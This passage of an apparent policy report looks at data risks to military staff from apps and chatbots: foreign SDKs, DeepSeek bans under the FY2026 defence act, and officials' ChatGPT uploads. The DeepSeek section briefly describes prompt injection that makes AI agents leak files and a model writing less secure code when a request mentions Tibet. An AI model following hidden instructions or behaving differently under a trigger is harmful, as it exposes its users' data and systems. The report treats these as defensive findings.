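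As with FaceApp, storing data abroad would not stop the Russian authorities from pressuring Pushwoosh, a Russian company. Its software was in almost 8,000 apps. A breach at the training centre could have revealed which units were about to deploy, but Pearson and Taylor found no evidence that the company had mishandled data.

Accounts conflict over what the Army's app sent to Pushwoosh. An Army spokesperson said that the notification feature had never been switched on, and the Army maintained that the app had collected nothing from its users, according to Army Times' *US Army app with Russian code reaped no user data, service says* (2022). Zach Edwards, the researcher who first noticed how widely developers used Pushwoosh's code, told Krebs on Security (2022) that the app's custom browser sent data to the company whenever a user clicked a link. The browser could have sent data while notifications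 were off, but then the Army was wrong to say that the app had collected nothing. No public record of the app's traffic shows which account is right.

Even after Reuters' investigation, Shinkle and colleagues found Pushwoosh's code in a military-themed app, Air Force Falcons, which is for fans of the Air Force Academy's sports teams.

A foreign government can benefit from an SDK only if the code is active, it sends something useful, and the government obtains what the company receives. The researchers confirmed only that Huawei's SDK was present. In the Pushwoosh case, it is disputed whether the Army's app sent anything. Neither case includes evidence that a foreign intelligence service obtained data or that anyone was harmed.

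### What the survey found

The researchers recruited the 103 respondents through a paid survey site and through service members who passed the link to colleagues. Nearly half were veterans and 36% were on active duty. About 71% mainly used a personal device, and only two people mainly used a government-issued one. The sample was not random, so its percentages may not hold for troops in general.

Respondents reported how often they or a family member used 24 of the apps, and rated how comfortable they were with 22 kinds of data and permissions. The researchers compared these answers with what each app did and found that 86 respondents (83.5%) used at least one app with a practice that made them uncomfortable. Ten of the other 17 used none of the 24 apps, so the share was 92% among respondents who used at least one.

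The threshold for inclusion in the 83.5% was low. A respondent who rarely opened a banking app and felt somewhat uncomfortable about camera access would count, even if the bank used the camera only to photograph cheques. The researchers also counted permissions an app could request, whether or not the respondent had granted them. The result shows that people use apps whose practices they dislike, but not that those apps had taken data from their phones.

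Respondents were most uncomfortable with apps collecting financial information, which 90% disliked. More than three quarters were extremely uncomfortable with code from each of the four countries in the Pentagon's strategy, but few knew which apps contained such code. 54% answered "maybe" and 8% "yes" when asked whether Hots&Cots had foreign code.

Many respondents trusted an app more because it was aimed at the military. Almost half said they would be less uncomfortable about sharing their base if such an app collected it, and only 15% said they would be more uncomfortable. "I trust military-affiliated apps and don't trust who I don't know," one wrote. This trust can be misplaced. The developer of Hots&Cots had served in the Army but did not know what was in the app.

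About 65% of respondents said they had received little or no guidance from their institution on using personal apps. Of those who had received some, 72% questioned whether it was adequate. Some of the veterans may have left before such guidance existed, so the figures do not show how well the Pentagon trains its current staff.

Respondents rated the effectiveness of seven remedies from 1 to 5. A phone warning about foreign or unknown third-party code scored highest (4.15), followed by a federal law against brokers trading in data about military people (4.14), independent audits of privacy disclosures (4.06) and stricter bans on foreign code (4.04). The differences among these four were not statistically significant. A Pentagon-approved app list, Pentagon privacy standards for these apps on personal devices and stricter app-store rules scored lower. No one in the study tried any of the remedies,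 so the ratings show only what people would welcome.

### What labels, vetting and warnings could catch

A truthful label could tell a soldier that a promotion study guide collects phone numbers, so the soldier could choose another app. The label would not reveal a Huawei SDK, because neither Google nor Apple shows the country of origin of the code inside an app, according to SC Media's *Military-focused apps contain foreign-sourced code, raising data security concerns* (2026). Even if the stores asked for this information, the developer of Hots&Cots could not have declared code that came with OneSignal's without the developer's knowledge. Independent auditors could find such code by inspecting the app, and could also correct labels that don't mention that an app collects names or email addresses.

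Vetting an app before approving it can detect hidden SDKs. The researchers found Huawei's code with a free tool that any reviewer could use. But a reviewer also has to know who owns the company behind an SDK, and Pushwoosh had given false information about that. The Army says its current rules would have kept out the training centre's app because they do not allow free software when a paid version is available. That rule would have stopped the free version of Pushwoosh even if nobody had discovered that the company was Russian, but it would not by itself have stopped the paid version.

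A reviewer also sees only the version submitted for approval. The Army found the training centre's app in a routine scan in March 2022, three years after people had stopped using it. An app can also load new code from someone else's server without being changed itself. In July 2026 federal workers had to install a White House app containing code from Elfsight, a company founded in Russia. Researchers at the security firm Atomic Computer found that Elfsight's servers controlled some of the app's code, according to SC Media's *US federal workers mandated to use app with Russian-founded vendor’s code* (2026). Elfsight could change that code after a reviewer had approved the app. The company says the Russian authorities have never asked it for data.

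A phone that checked its apps after every update could warn the owner when a new SDK appeared. This would help most on personal devices, which the Pentagon does not control. The phone would need a reliable list of SDKs and their owners, and until 2022 such a list might have described Pushwoosh as American. The phone could also miss code that an app loads from a server while running.

Phone owners might also soon start dismissing warnings if they saw too many. A phone that flagged all foreign code would flag more than a fifth of the apps in the study, including those with British or Canadian code. The warning on Hots&Cots would have been correct about the Huawei SDK, but a soldier could not have learned from it whether the SDK was sending anything.

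A developer can also collect data on its own servers and sell it. Neither a warning on the phone nor a review of the app alone would reveal the sale, and Shinkle and colleagues could not see what happened on the developers' servers either. A law against brokers buying or selling data about military people would apply to such sales wherever the app's code came from. Respondents rated this kind of law almost as highly as phone warnings.

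## DeepSeek on Pentagon computers, and the bans on foreign apps

Shinkle and colleagues had to take apps apart to find their Chinese code, but the privacy policy of DeepSeek, a chatbot made by a company in Hangzhou, China, stated that the company stored users' data in China. Pentagon employees still used the chatbot on their work computers in January 2025. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website within days, and in December Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove all of the company's AI from its systems.

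### The last week of January 2025

DeepSeek released its app on 10 January 2025 and soon overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to Stars and Stripes. Some American military personnel had begun downloading DeepSeek's code to their workstations in autumn 2024, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon's security teams did not object at the time because the link to China was not clear to them.

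On Friday 24 January the Navy emailed sailors telling them not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity". The email was a reminder of guidance from September 2023, according to a Navy spokesman, Cmdr. Tim Hawkins, who told Stars and Stripes that it named DeepSeek only as the latest example of how that guidance applied. CNBC reported the email on 28 January, and other outlets described it as a new ban. Firstpost's *US Pentagon blocks DeepSeek AI after employees found connecting to Chinese servers* (2025) dated the ban to 31 January.

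Jane Rathbun, then the Navy's acting chief information officer, had issued the guidance in a memo. According to Federal News Network, she warned that language models save every prompt, which puts operational security at risk. She cautioned sailors against using AI in operations until the Navy had approved it for a controlled environment, and warned that typing sensitive material into a chatbot could accidentally release secrets.

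These warnings apply equally to American and Chinese chatbots, but a sailor who saw only the headlines about DeepSeek could have concluded that ChatGPT was acceptable. The email also seems to have gone further than the memo, because CNBC quoted it as forbidding personal use as well as work use. It was therefore unclear whether a sailor who asked DeepSeek for a recipe on a private phone was breaking a rule.

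Pentagon staff connected to DeepSeek's servers in China from their work computers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website late on Tuesday 28 January. On Wednesday some employees saw the words "Website Blocked", but others could still open the chatbot. Bloomberg based this account on an unnamed defence official, a second unnamed person and correspondence its reporters had seen.

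The Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek, although it already restricted what staff could enter into commercial chatbots. The Army's June 2024 guidance warned about privacy and security but discouraged commanders from banning generative AI outright.

In its report, Bloomberg did not say how many employees had used the chatbot or what they had typed. On 10 February, four senators asked the Pentagon for the number in a letter that Senator Budd's office (2025) published. They also asked whether Chinese servers had been able to extract sensitive information, and what the Pentagon had done about the employees involved.

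Even a harmless prompt from a work computer can reveal where it came from. A website sees each visitor's internet address, and public registries list the blocks of addresses that belong to the Pentagon. DeepSeek could therefore have picked out prompts from Pentagon networks without knowing anyone's name. A prompt from a soldier's phone on a home connection would be harder to spot, unless the soldier had registered with a recognisable email address or phone number.

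### What DeepSeek collects, and what Chinese law requires

DeepSeek's privacy policy in January 2025 allowed the company to collect whatever users typed, said or uploaded, along with their chat history, account details, device model, IP address and typing rhythm. According to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic*, the policy placed this data on servers in China under Chinese law and said the company would comply with government requests for it.

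China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must get approval first, but a company that objected could not count on an independent court to hear its case.

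The intelligence law does not specify what an agency may demand, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency would use it to copy a foreign user's entire chat history. A company that received such a demand would have to keep it secret. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not address the concern, because handing over data under the intelligence law would be legal in China.

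There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has given the prompts of American military staff to a Chinese intelligence agency. An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no proof. South Korea's data protection regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a business belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The regulator did not find that the Chinese state had obtained the prompts.

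On 29 January, in the same week as the Pentagon's block, the security company Wiz announced that it had found one of DeepSeek's databases open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is not publicly known whether anyone else had found it first. While it was open, any country's intelligence service could have copied these conversations, including any from Pentagon employees, without relying on Chinese law to get them.

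### The same model on an American server

Thousands of Pentagon personnel were using DeepSeek that week without sending anything to China. They used it through Ask Sage, a software platform the Pentagon had authorised. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Bloomberg that the platform did not connect users directly to Chinese servers. Chaillan had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is technically plausible because DeepSeek offers its AI in two forms.

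DeepSeek's app and website send the user's prompt to the company's servers, where a model generates an answer, and the company can keep a copy of both. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers set during training that a model uses to generate answers. R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, most of them weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run the model elsewhere, such as in a data centre in Virginia, without DeepSeek receiving the prompts.

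A file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself. It contains numbers, which a separate program combines with the prompt to calculate the answer. That program could send data elsewhere, so the operator needs to trust it, but can also disconnect the server from the internet. Some file formats allow an attacker to hide code among the weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. Operators can avoid this by using a format that holds only numbers.

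Even on an American server, the model behaves the way DeepSeek trained it to. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of its answers to ordinary requests. The rate rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted them. A programmer who used such code could give an attacker a way into a system without sending any prompts to China.

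Another risk comes from AI agents, which are models that can act for their users, for example by reading email and opening files. An attacker can hide instructions, such as an order to forward a document, in a message the agent will read. An agent that can send email could then leak a file even if the model runs on a Pentagon server. NIST reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Newer models may do better or worse.

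A model can also give politically slanted answers wherever it runs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service has warned, according to Axios, that DeepSeek's spread creates a channel for Chinese propaganda in the West. A slanted answer could mislead a staff officer who asked for a summary of events in the Taiwan Strait, although it would not expose the officer's data.

Whoever runs the server may also keep the prompts. If that is an American platform, a thief could steal them, or an American court could order the platform to hand them over. China could compel the platform to do so only if it had staff or business in China.

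These risks also apply to models made outside China. Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for all the AI it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address unauthorised access and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data to change how it behaves.

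### What Section 1532 requires

Section 1532 of the same act deals with particular companies, and it treats DeepSeek's hosted service and its weights alike. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

Its first clause requires the Secretary of Defense to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The act became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Secretary 30 days to order the removal. Because the definition depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs, the Pentagon would now need a waiver to use DeepSeek through a platform such as Ask Sage.

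The second clause, which covers other companies, is much weaker. It gave the Secretary the same 30 days to "consider issuing" guidance on removing their AI, and only if the Secretary decided that the AI posed a risk to national security. The Secretary could therefore comply by considering guidance and not issuing any.

A company can fall under this second clause if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if one of those countries has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it. It can also fall under the clause if it appears on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Commerce Department's screening list for exporters. The screening list includes companies from many other countries.

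Several summaries nevertheless describe a general ban. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, says that the section prohibits the Pentagon from using AI systems from all four countries. The Congressional Research Service also wrote that the prohibition extends to systems from these countries. Neither mentions that the Secretary only has to consider acting against companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer.

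The Pentagon lists Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as a Chinese military company. The second clause therefore applies to Alibaba, but Section 1532 does not by itself require anyone to delete Qwen from a Pentagon computer. Under a separate rule, the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers may not award new contracts after 30 June 2026 to Chinese military companies operating in the United States, with some exceptions. But an employee who downloads Qwen's free weights does not sign a contract with Alibaba.

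The third clause bars contractors from using DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI for work on a Pentagon contract. The ban took effect 30 days after the act became law, and it extends to another company's AI only if the Secretary issues guidance against that company. An engineer at a defence contractor may not use DeepSeek to shorten a report for the Pentagon, even on a private phone, but may still use it to plan a holiday.

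For the Pentagon's own staff, the removal order in Section 1532 covers only "the systems and devices of the Department of Defense", which do not include a soldier's personal phone. The order therefore does not forbid a soldier from pasting a duty roster into DeepSeek on that phone, though other rules on handling official information may.

The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for scientific research, for national security testing and training, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions", a term that could cover a great deal. The Secretary must take the steps they consider necessary to reduce the risks of a waiver, but Section 1532 does not require the Pentagon to publish waivers or report them to Congress.

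The Pentagon does not appear to have published guidance under the section. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the Secretary considered acting against Alibaba or any other company, or whether any office has a waiver for DeepSeek.

Congress wrote a separate provision for the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes. Section 6604 covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", while Section 1532 covers any AI the company develops. DeepSeek's weights inside another company's product might therefore fall outside Section 6604.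 Intelligence agencies that belong to the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, must also comply with Section 1532.

### American products built on DeepSeek

Section 1532 does not specify how to treat an American product based on DeepSeek's weights. A company can download the weights, train them further on its own data and sell the result under another name. Lawyers could argue over whether DeepSeek still counts as the developer.

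On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Nagle (2026) described the order in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* when it became public in October. The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions. The order does not apply to the Pentagon or to the civilian agencies' own national security systems.

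The department's reasons for the ban included the transfer of data to servers in China, possible malware and the overall risk to federal computer systems (Johnson, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The first reason does not apply to a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server and sends nothing to China. China objected to the ban (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026).

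Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will struggle to track DeepSeek inside other companies' products, so the order may be hard to carry out. A network administrator can see a computer connecting to DeepSeek's website, but a chatbot running a renamed copy of the model in Virginia looks like any other American service. The agency has to rely on the seller to disclose where the model came from, much as the developer of Hots&Cots had to rely on OneSignal to disclose the Huawei code.

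### Which devices other bans cover

Most governments that have banned foreign apps for their staff have done so only on government-owned devices. India's army also applied its ban to soldiers' private phones.

| Ban | Devices it covers | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Indian army, 89 apps, July 2020 | Soldiers' personal phones | One officer's failed lawsuit, no overall figures |
| United States, TikTok, December 2022 | Government devices and equipment that contractors use for government work | No overall figures |
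| Taiwan, DeepSeek, January 2025 | Devices of government agencies and critical infrastructure | No overall figures |
| Australia, DeepSeek, February 2025 | All federal government systems and devices | No overall figures |
| South Korean defence ministry, DeepSeek, February 2025 | Ministry computers with internet access | The ministry blocked the service itself, but there are no figures for attempts to use it |

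India's list included TikTok and many other Chinese apps, but also Facebook, Instagram and the dating app Tinder, which are American. The army was worried about foreign agents who befriended soldiers online. In December 2019 Indian police had arrested seven sailors on suspicion of passing information to Pakistan, after agents reportedly approached them through social media. Agents can approach soldiers on American apps as easily as on Chinese ones, so banning only Chinese apps would not have solved the problem.

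An Indian officer, Lt. Col. P.K. Choudhary, asked the Delhi High Court to let him keep his Facebook account, but lost in August 2020. The army had ordered soldiers to delete their accounts as well as the apps. The rule on accounts was easier to enforce, because a security officer can search for a soldier's public profile without taking the soldier's phone. Such a search would not reveal a weather app or a private chatbot account.

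The American TikTok ban covers contractors' equipment as well as the government's, according to DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*, a notice about purchasing rules. It can include an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for a government contract. The ban does not stop other websites from sending data to TikTok. Master and colleagues found TikTok's tracker in the Army's web traffic more than a year after Congress passed the ban. An employee who never installed the app could have triggered the tracker by opening a web page that contained it.

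The DoD Inspector General's *The DoD's Use of Mobile Applications* (2023) is the best public evidence on how well the Pentagon controls apps on its own phones. Auditors examined a phone service that DISA ran for at least 26 of the Pentagon's 46 organisations. The service managed about 140,000 devices, and users could install almost any app from the public stores. On one organisation's phones, auditors found games, dating apps and two apps from a Chinese drone maker. The Pentagon had banned the purchase and use of all off-the-shelf drones in 2018, and Congress had banned Chinese ones the following year.

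The organisations using DISA's service also had trouble checking what their staff installed. An official at one complained about having to ask DISA for a report, then wait for DISA to decide whether an app was dangerous and find out who had downloaded it. DISA replied that its user agreement told people to download only approved apps for personal use. The auditors read several versions of the agreement and found no such instruction.

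The Defense Logistics Agency restricted its phones much more tightly. It blocked the public app stores and required a risk assessment of every app before anyone could install it. It also turned off GPS, whereas DISA's service left location features on unless the user turned them off. The auditors concluded that the agency's restrictions had reduced the risk of leaks and malware. When staff can install only approved apps, administrators don't need to identify every dangerous one.

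The inspector general made 16 recommendations and considered 14 unresolved when the report appeared in February 2023. The recommendations included removing unauthorised apps and limiting access to public app stores. In 2025 the four senators asked whether the Pentagon had carried them all out. An undated record from the DoD Inspector General still lists a recommendation for regular training on phones and apps as open.

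The auditors examined phones before DeepSeek became popular, so they could not check whether anyone installed it on a government phone in January 2025. Their findings still show why blocking DeepSeek's website on the Pentagon's networks might not have been enough. A government phone that connects through a commercial phone company can bypass those networks, so DISA may also have had to remove or hide the app on the phone itself. The senators asked whether the app was gone from all the Pentagon's devices.

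### Whether origin is a good guide to risk

The case for banning DeepSeek's hosted service on government devices is strong. The company stores prompts in China, where the government can demand them, and users probably wouldn't learn of a demand because of secrecy rules. If the Pentagon waited for proof of a handover before acting, staff could send years of drafts and questions to China in the meantime. The ban also disrupts little work, because staff can use other chatbots for most of the same tasks.

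Blocking the app also protects staff from criminals who exploit its popularity. Brovko reports in *The Pentagon and the US Congress prohibit their personnel from using DeepSeek* that in January 2025 House of Representatives officials warned staff that people were already using DeepSeek to spread malware, and restricted it on all House-issued devices. Someone looking for a popular new chatbot may download a fake version by mistake.

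The case for banning the weights is weaker, at least as protection against leaks. When an American operator runs them on a secure server, the Chinese government has no more access to the prompts than it would if the model were American. The concerns about insecure code and hijacked agents are reasonable, but testers can look for these problems in any model. They could still miss a flaw that an attacker had designed to appear only in rare circumstances. That risk is a stronger reason to exclude a Chinese model from sensitive programming than from routine summarising, but Section 1532 distinguishes between such uses only through waivers.

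A ban on foreign apps also would not prevent most of the leaks in the earlier cases. Strava is American, as are many of the brokers that sell location data on troops, and Pushwoosh passed as American for years. Data held by an American company can still reach China. In their letter about DeepSeek, the senators mentioned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into at least eight American telecommunications companies.

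A security officer who knows which country an app comes from knows which government can compel the company to hand over data, and that government may be the one the officer most needs to keep out. The officer would still have to find out how much the app collects, how long the company keeps the data and how well it protects its servers. An American app that sells its users' precise locations may endanger troops in the Middle East more than a Chinese puzzle game that works without an internet connection.

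Bans that name companies also become outdated as new companies appear. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's future models, but the mandatory ban would not cover a new Chinese chatbot from an unrelated company until the Secretary issued guidance or Congress changed the law. A ban on every app from China would avoid this delay, but it would also prohibit many harmless apps.

Taiwan's defence ministry has a rule for troops that restricts what information they can enter into any generative AI service, regardless of the app's nationality. Such a rule does not need updating whenever a new chatbot appears, and it can apply to private phones as well as official ones. But it depends on each person recognising sensitive information while typing, and administrators cannot see prompts typed on private phones.

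## What officials have told ChatGPT

Administrators can at least detect when someone on a government network sends a file to a chatbot. In summer 2025, sensors at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps secure US federal networks, flagged files that its acting director had uploaded to ChatGPT. A few months later, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, found that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had been asking the chatbot to polish reports on covert operations.

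### What OpenAI keeps after a conversation

OpenAI holds much more than the text of a conversation. Its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in September, lists uploaded files, pictures and recordings, data from any other services the user has connected, and the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. OpenAI also records the time of each visit, the internet address and details of the device. It estimates the user's location from the internet address and gets a precise location if the user chooses to share it. ChatGPT can also save memories, which are notes about the user that it uses in later conversations.

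The times and internet addresses of prompts can be revealing even when their content is not. Suppose a staff officer asks ChatGPT for recipes every evening, from home for a year and then from a hotel in Warsaw for two weeks. Anyone with the account's log can see the trip.

OpenAI shows ads to people on its free and Go plans and records which ads they view. It says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. If so, a soldier's prompts should not end up with data brokers the way coordinates collected by a weather app do.

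Conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary chat" for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can save files separately from the conversation, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains, so a soldier who deletes a chat about a duty roster may leave the roster itself in the account. If ChatGPT has used the soldier's email or calendar in a conversation, disconnecting those services does not remove the data from that conversation, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

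A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may read personal users' conversations. OpenAI gives four reasons for this access: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user or fixing a fault, dealing with legal matters, and improving its models, which users can opt out of. The company logs this access and advises people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review.

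Organisations that pay for business accounts get different terms:

| | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Use in training models | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in |
| How long chats remain | Until the user deletes them | The same by default, but Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Access by OpenAI's staff | For the four reasons above | On Enterprise accounts, to resolve incidents, to recover chats with permission, or where the law requires it |
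| Access by the employer | No access to chats | Administrators can read chats |

The rule on training comes from the business commitments OpenAI (2026) published in January, and the 90-day minimum comes from OpenAI's training site. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, summarised the limits on staff access to Enterprise chats. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, eligible organisations can also choose the country where OpenAI stores their data, and some can hold their own encryption keys.

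These published commitments contain no separate terms for governments, so a government agency's protection depends on its own contract. An agency can also run a chatbot inside its own network. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, built one called DHSChat that keeps prompts and documents inside federal networks.

A personal ChatGPT account remains personal even if it is registered with a work email address. If an officer uses a military address, OpenAI may tell the armed forces that the account exists. They could use this to find staff who had signed up, but not to read what those staff had typed.

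### The acting director's contracting papers

Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director in May 2025 and soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. That summer he uploaded agency contracting documents marked "for official use only", according to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version of ChatGPT* (2026). The label is for sensitive but unclassified information that is not for public release. Politico's sources were four DHS officials who spoke anonymously because they feared retribution.

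In the statement Politico quoted, CISA did not deny the uploads, but its account of the dates and the permission differed from that of the four officials. The officials said CISA's sensors had flagged the uploads in August, and one said there were several warnings in the first week alone. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July. They could both be right if the system scanned older traffic and raised the alerts weeks later. Otherwise, either the officials or the agency had the dates wrong. Only the logs could show what happened.

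The accounts agree that Gottumukkala had permission to use the app. McCarthy described it as a temporary exception "granted to some employees", with DHS controls in place, and called his use "short-term and limited". Politico reported that DHS blocked the app for its other employees at the time. One of the officials said Gottumukkala had pressed CISA into giving him access, "and then he abused it". CISA has not said publicly whether the exception allowed him to upload restricted documents, or what the controls were.

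CISA normally blocks ChatGPT, but the exception for its director meant that the sensors could report his uploads but not stop them. The alerts led to a prompt investigation. In August Gottumukkala met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss the uploads and the handling of such documents, and senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had caused harm. The alerts may not have ended his use of ChatGPT, because CISA says he had stopped before August.

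Politico wrote that OpenAI could use material uploaded to the public version of ChatGPT to help answer other people's prompts. This is possible if the account's settings allowed training. But a model does not store its training material as a searchable archive, and it seldom reproduces a document it has seen only once, so a foreign intelligence service could not count on getting the documents by asking ChatGPT for them. The copy on OpenAI's servers was a greater risk, because anyone who broke into the account or the company's systems could have read it in full.

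OpenAI may have had to keep its copy of the contracting papers that summer even if CISA had asked it to delete them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal court had ordered OpenAI to preserve personal users' chats even if the users deleted them. OpenAI said it was complying but was challenging the demand. The order still applied in August.

Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. He also requested a list of the files, the records behind the exception and an unredacted copy of the DHS review by 19 February (Grassley, 2026). CISA does not appear to have published a reply, and the review's conclusion is not public. By November 2026, Nick Andersen was CISA's acting director, according to *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight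 need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026).

There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service obtained the papers. Their value would depend on their contents, which Politico did not describe in detail. Contracting documents can show which companies maintain an agency's systems and when their work begins. An attacker who cannot break into the agency might try one of those companies instead, though nobody has reported that happening in this case.

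### The Chinese reports on "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The six-part plan included hostile social media comments about her and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead using other tools.

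OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the user as someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on other "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In the CNN article *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Lyngaas likens ChatGPT to a diary of the operations.

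The company's investigators took details from the prompts and searched for traces of them on the public internet:

| What the user told ChatGPT | What OpenAI found elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi used a particular hashtag | A small number of posts with that hashtag on several platforms, from late October |
| Operators had built a website exposing personal details of more than 20 dissidents, under a distinctive name | A website with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 |
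| Operators had spread false news of the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone | A 2023 Voice of America report on such rumours, and an account that had posted an obituary |
| Operators had created fake accounts on the social network Bluesky in dissidents' names | Five accounts resembling one dissident, all created on the same day |
| Operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No outside confirmation |
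| One province had 300 people working on such operations | No outside confirmation |

In the reports, the user listed more than 100 tactics, such as provoking a dissident into an angry reply and then reporting the reply to the platform thousands of times. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on their own computers. The user also described how operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a dissident's social media account taken down.

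The matches make the reports hard to dismiss as invention. A rare hashtag that appears in a private prompt and then on several platforms is strong evidence that the user knew about the campaign. The claims about staff numbers and success are weaker, because people who write progress reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. Even by the user's own count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

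OpenAI banned the account and published its findings. Investigators had evidence of only one account used by the agency, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*, but the account's prompts described hundreds of staff and several years of operations. If the user had edited the reports with one of the Chinese models that the teams were already running on their own computers, OpenAI would have learned nothing from them.

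A chatbot company can therefore learn a government's secrets from a single careless user, without breaking into anything. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share data with government authorities if it decides that a user has broken its terms, but OpenAI did not say in its report whether it gave the prompts to American intelligence. Even if it did not, American analysts could read the published report. DeepSeek, which stores users' prompts in China, could learn as much from an American official. The Chinese user's case shows that this is feasible, but it is not evidence that China has done it.

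The same OpenAI report describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts. The users posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm and offered paid advisory work, much like the fake recruiters that the US Army's intelligence chief had warned about. They asked ChatGPT where federal employees were concentrated and how to install live face-swapping software. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai. Their prompts revealed whom they were trying to approach, but OpenAI could not tell whether they had sent the emails or received any replies.

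In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of Chinese users who had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports. One report explained how the operators kept backup accounts and separated their activities so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. The people who wrote it probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, which suggests that contractors can expose a government's work as easily as its own staff can.

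### Links, databases, warrants and stolen passwords

Users sometimes publish conversations themselves. ChatGPT can create a link to a chat, and anyone who has the link can read it. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. The users had ticked a box that let search engines find the chats, though some may not have understood what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. A foreign intelligence service could have found those chats with only a search engine and kept copies after the links disappeared from the results.

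Companies can also expose conversations by mistake, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 with a database that required no password. Users can prevent this kind of leak only by not typing the information.

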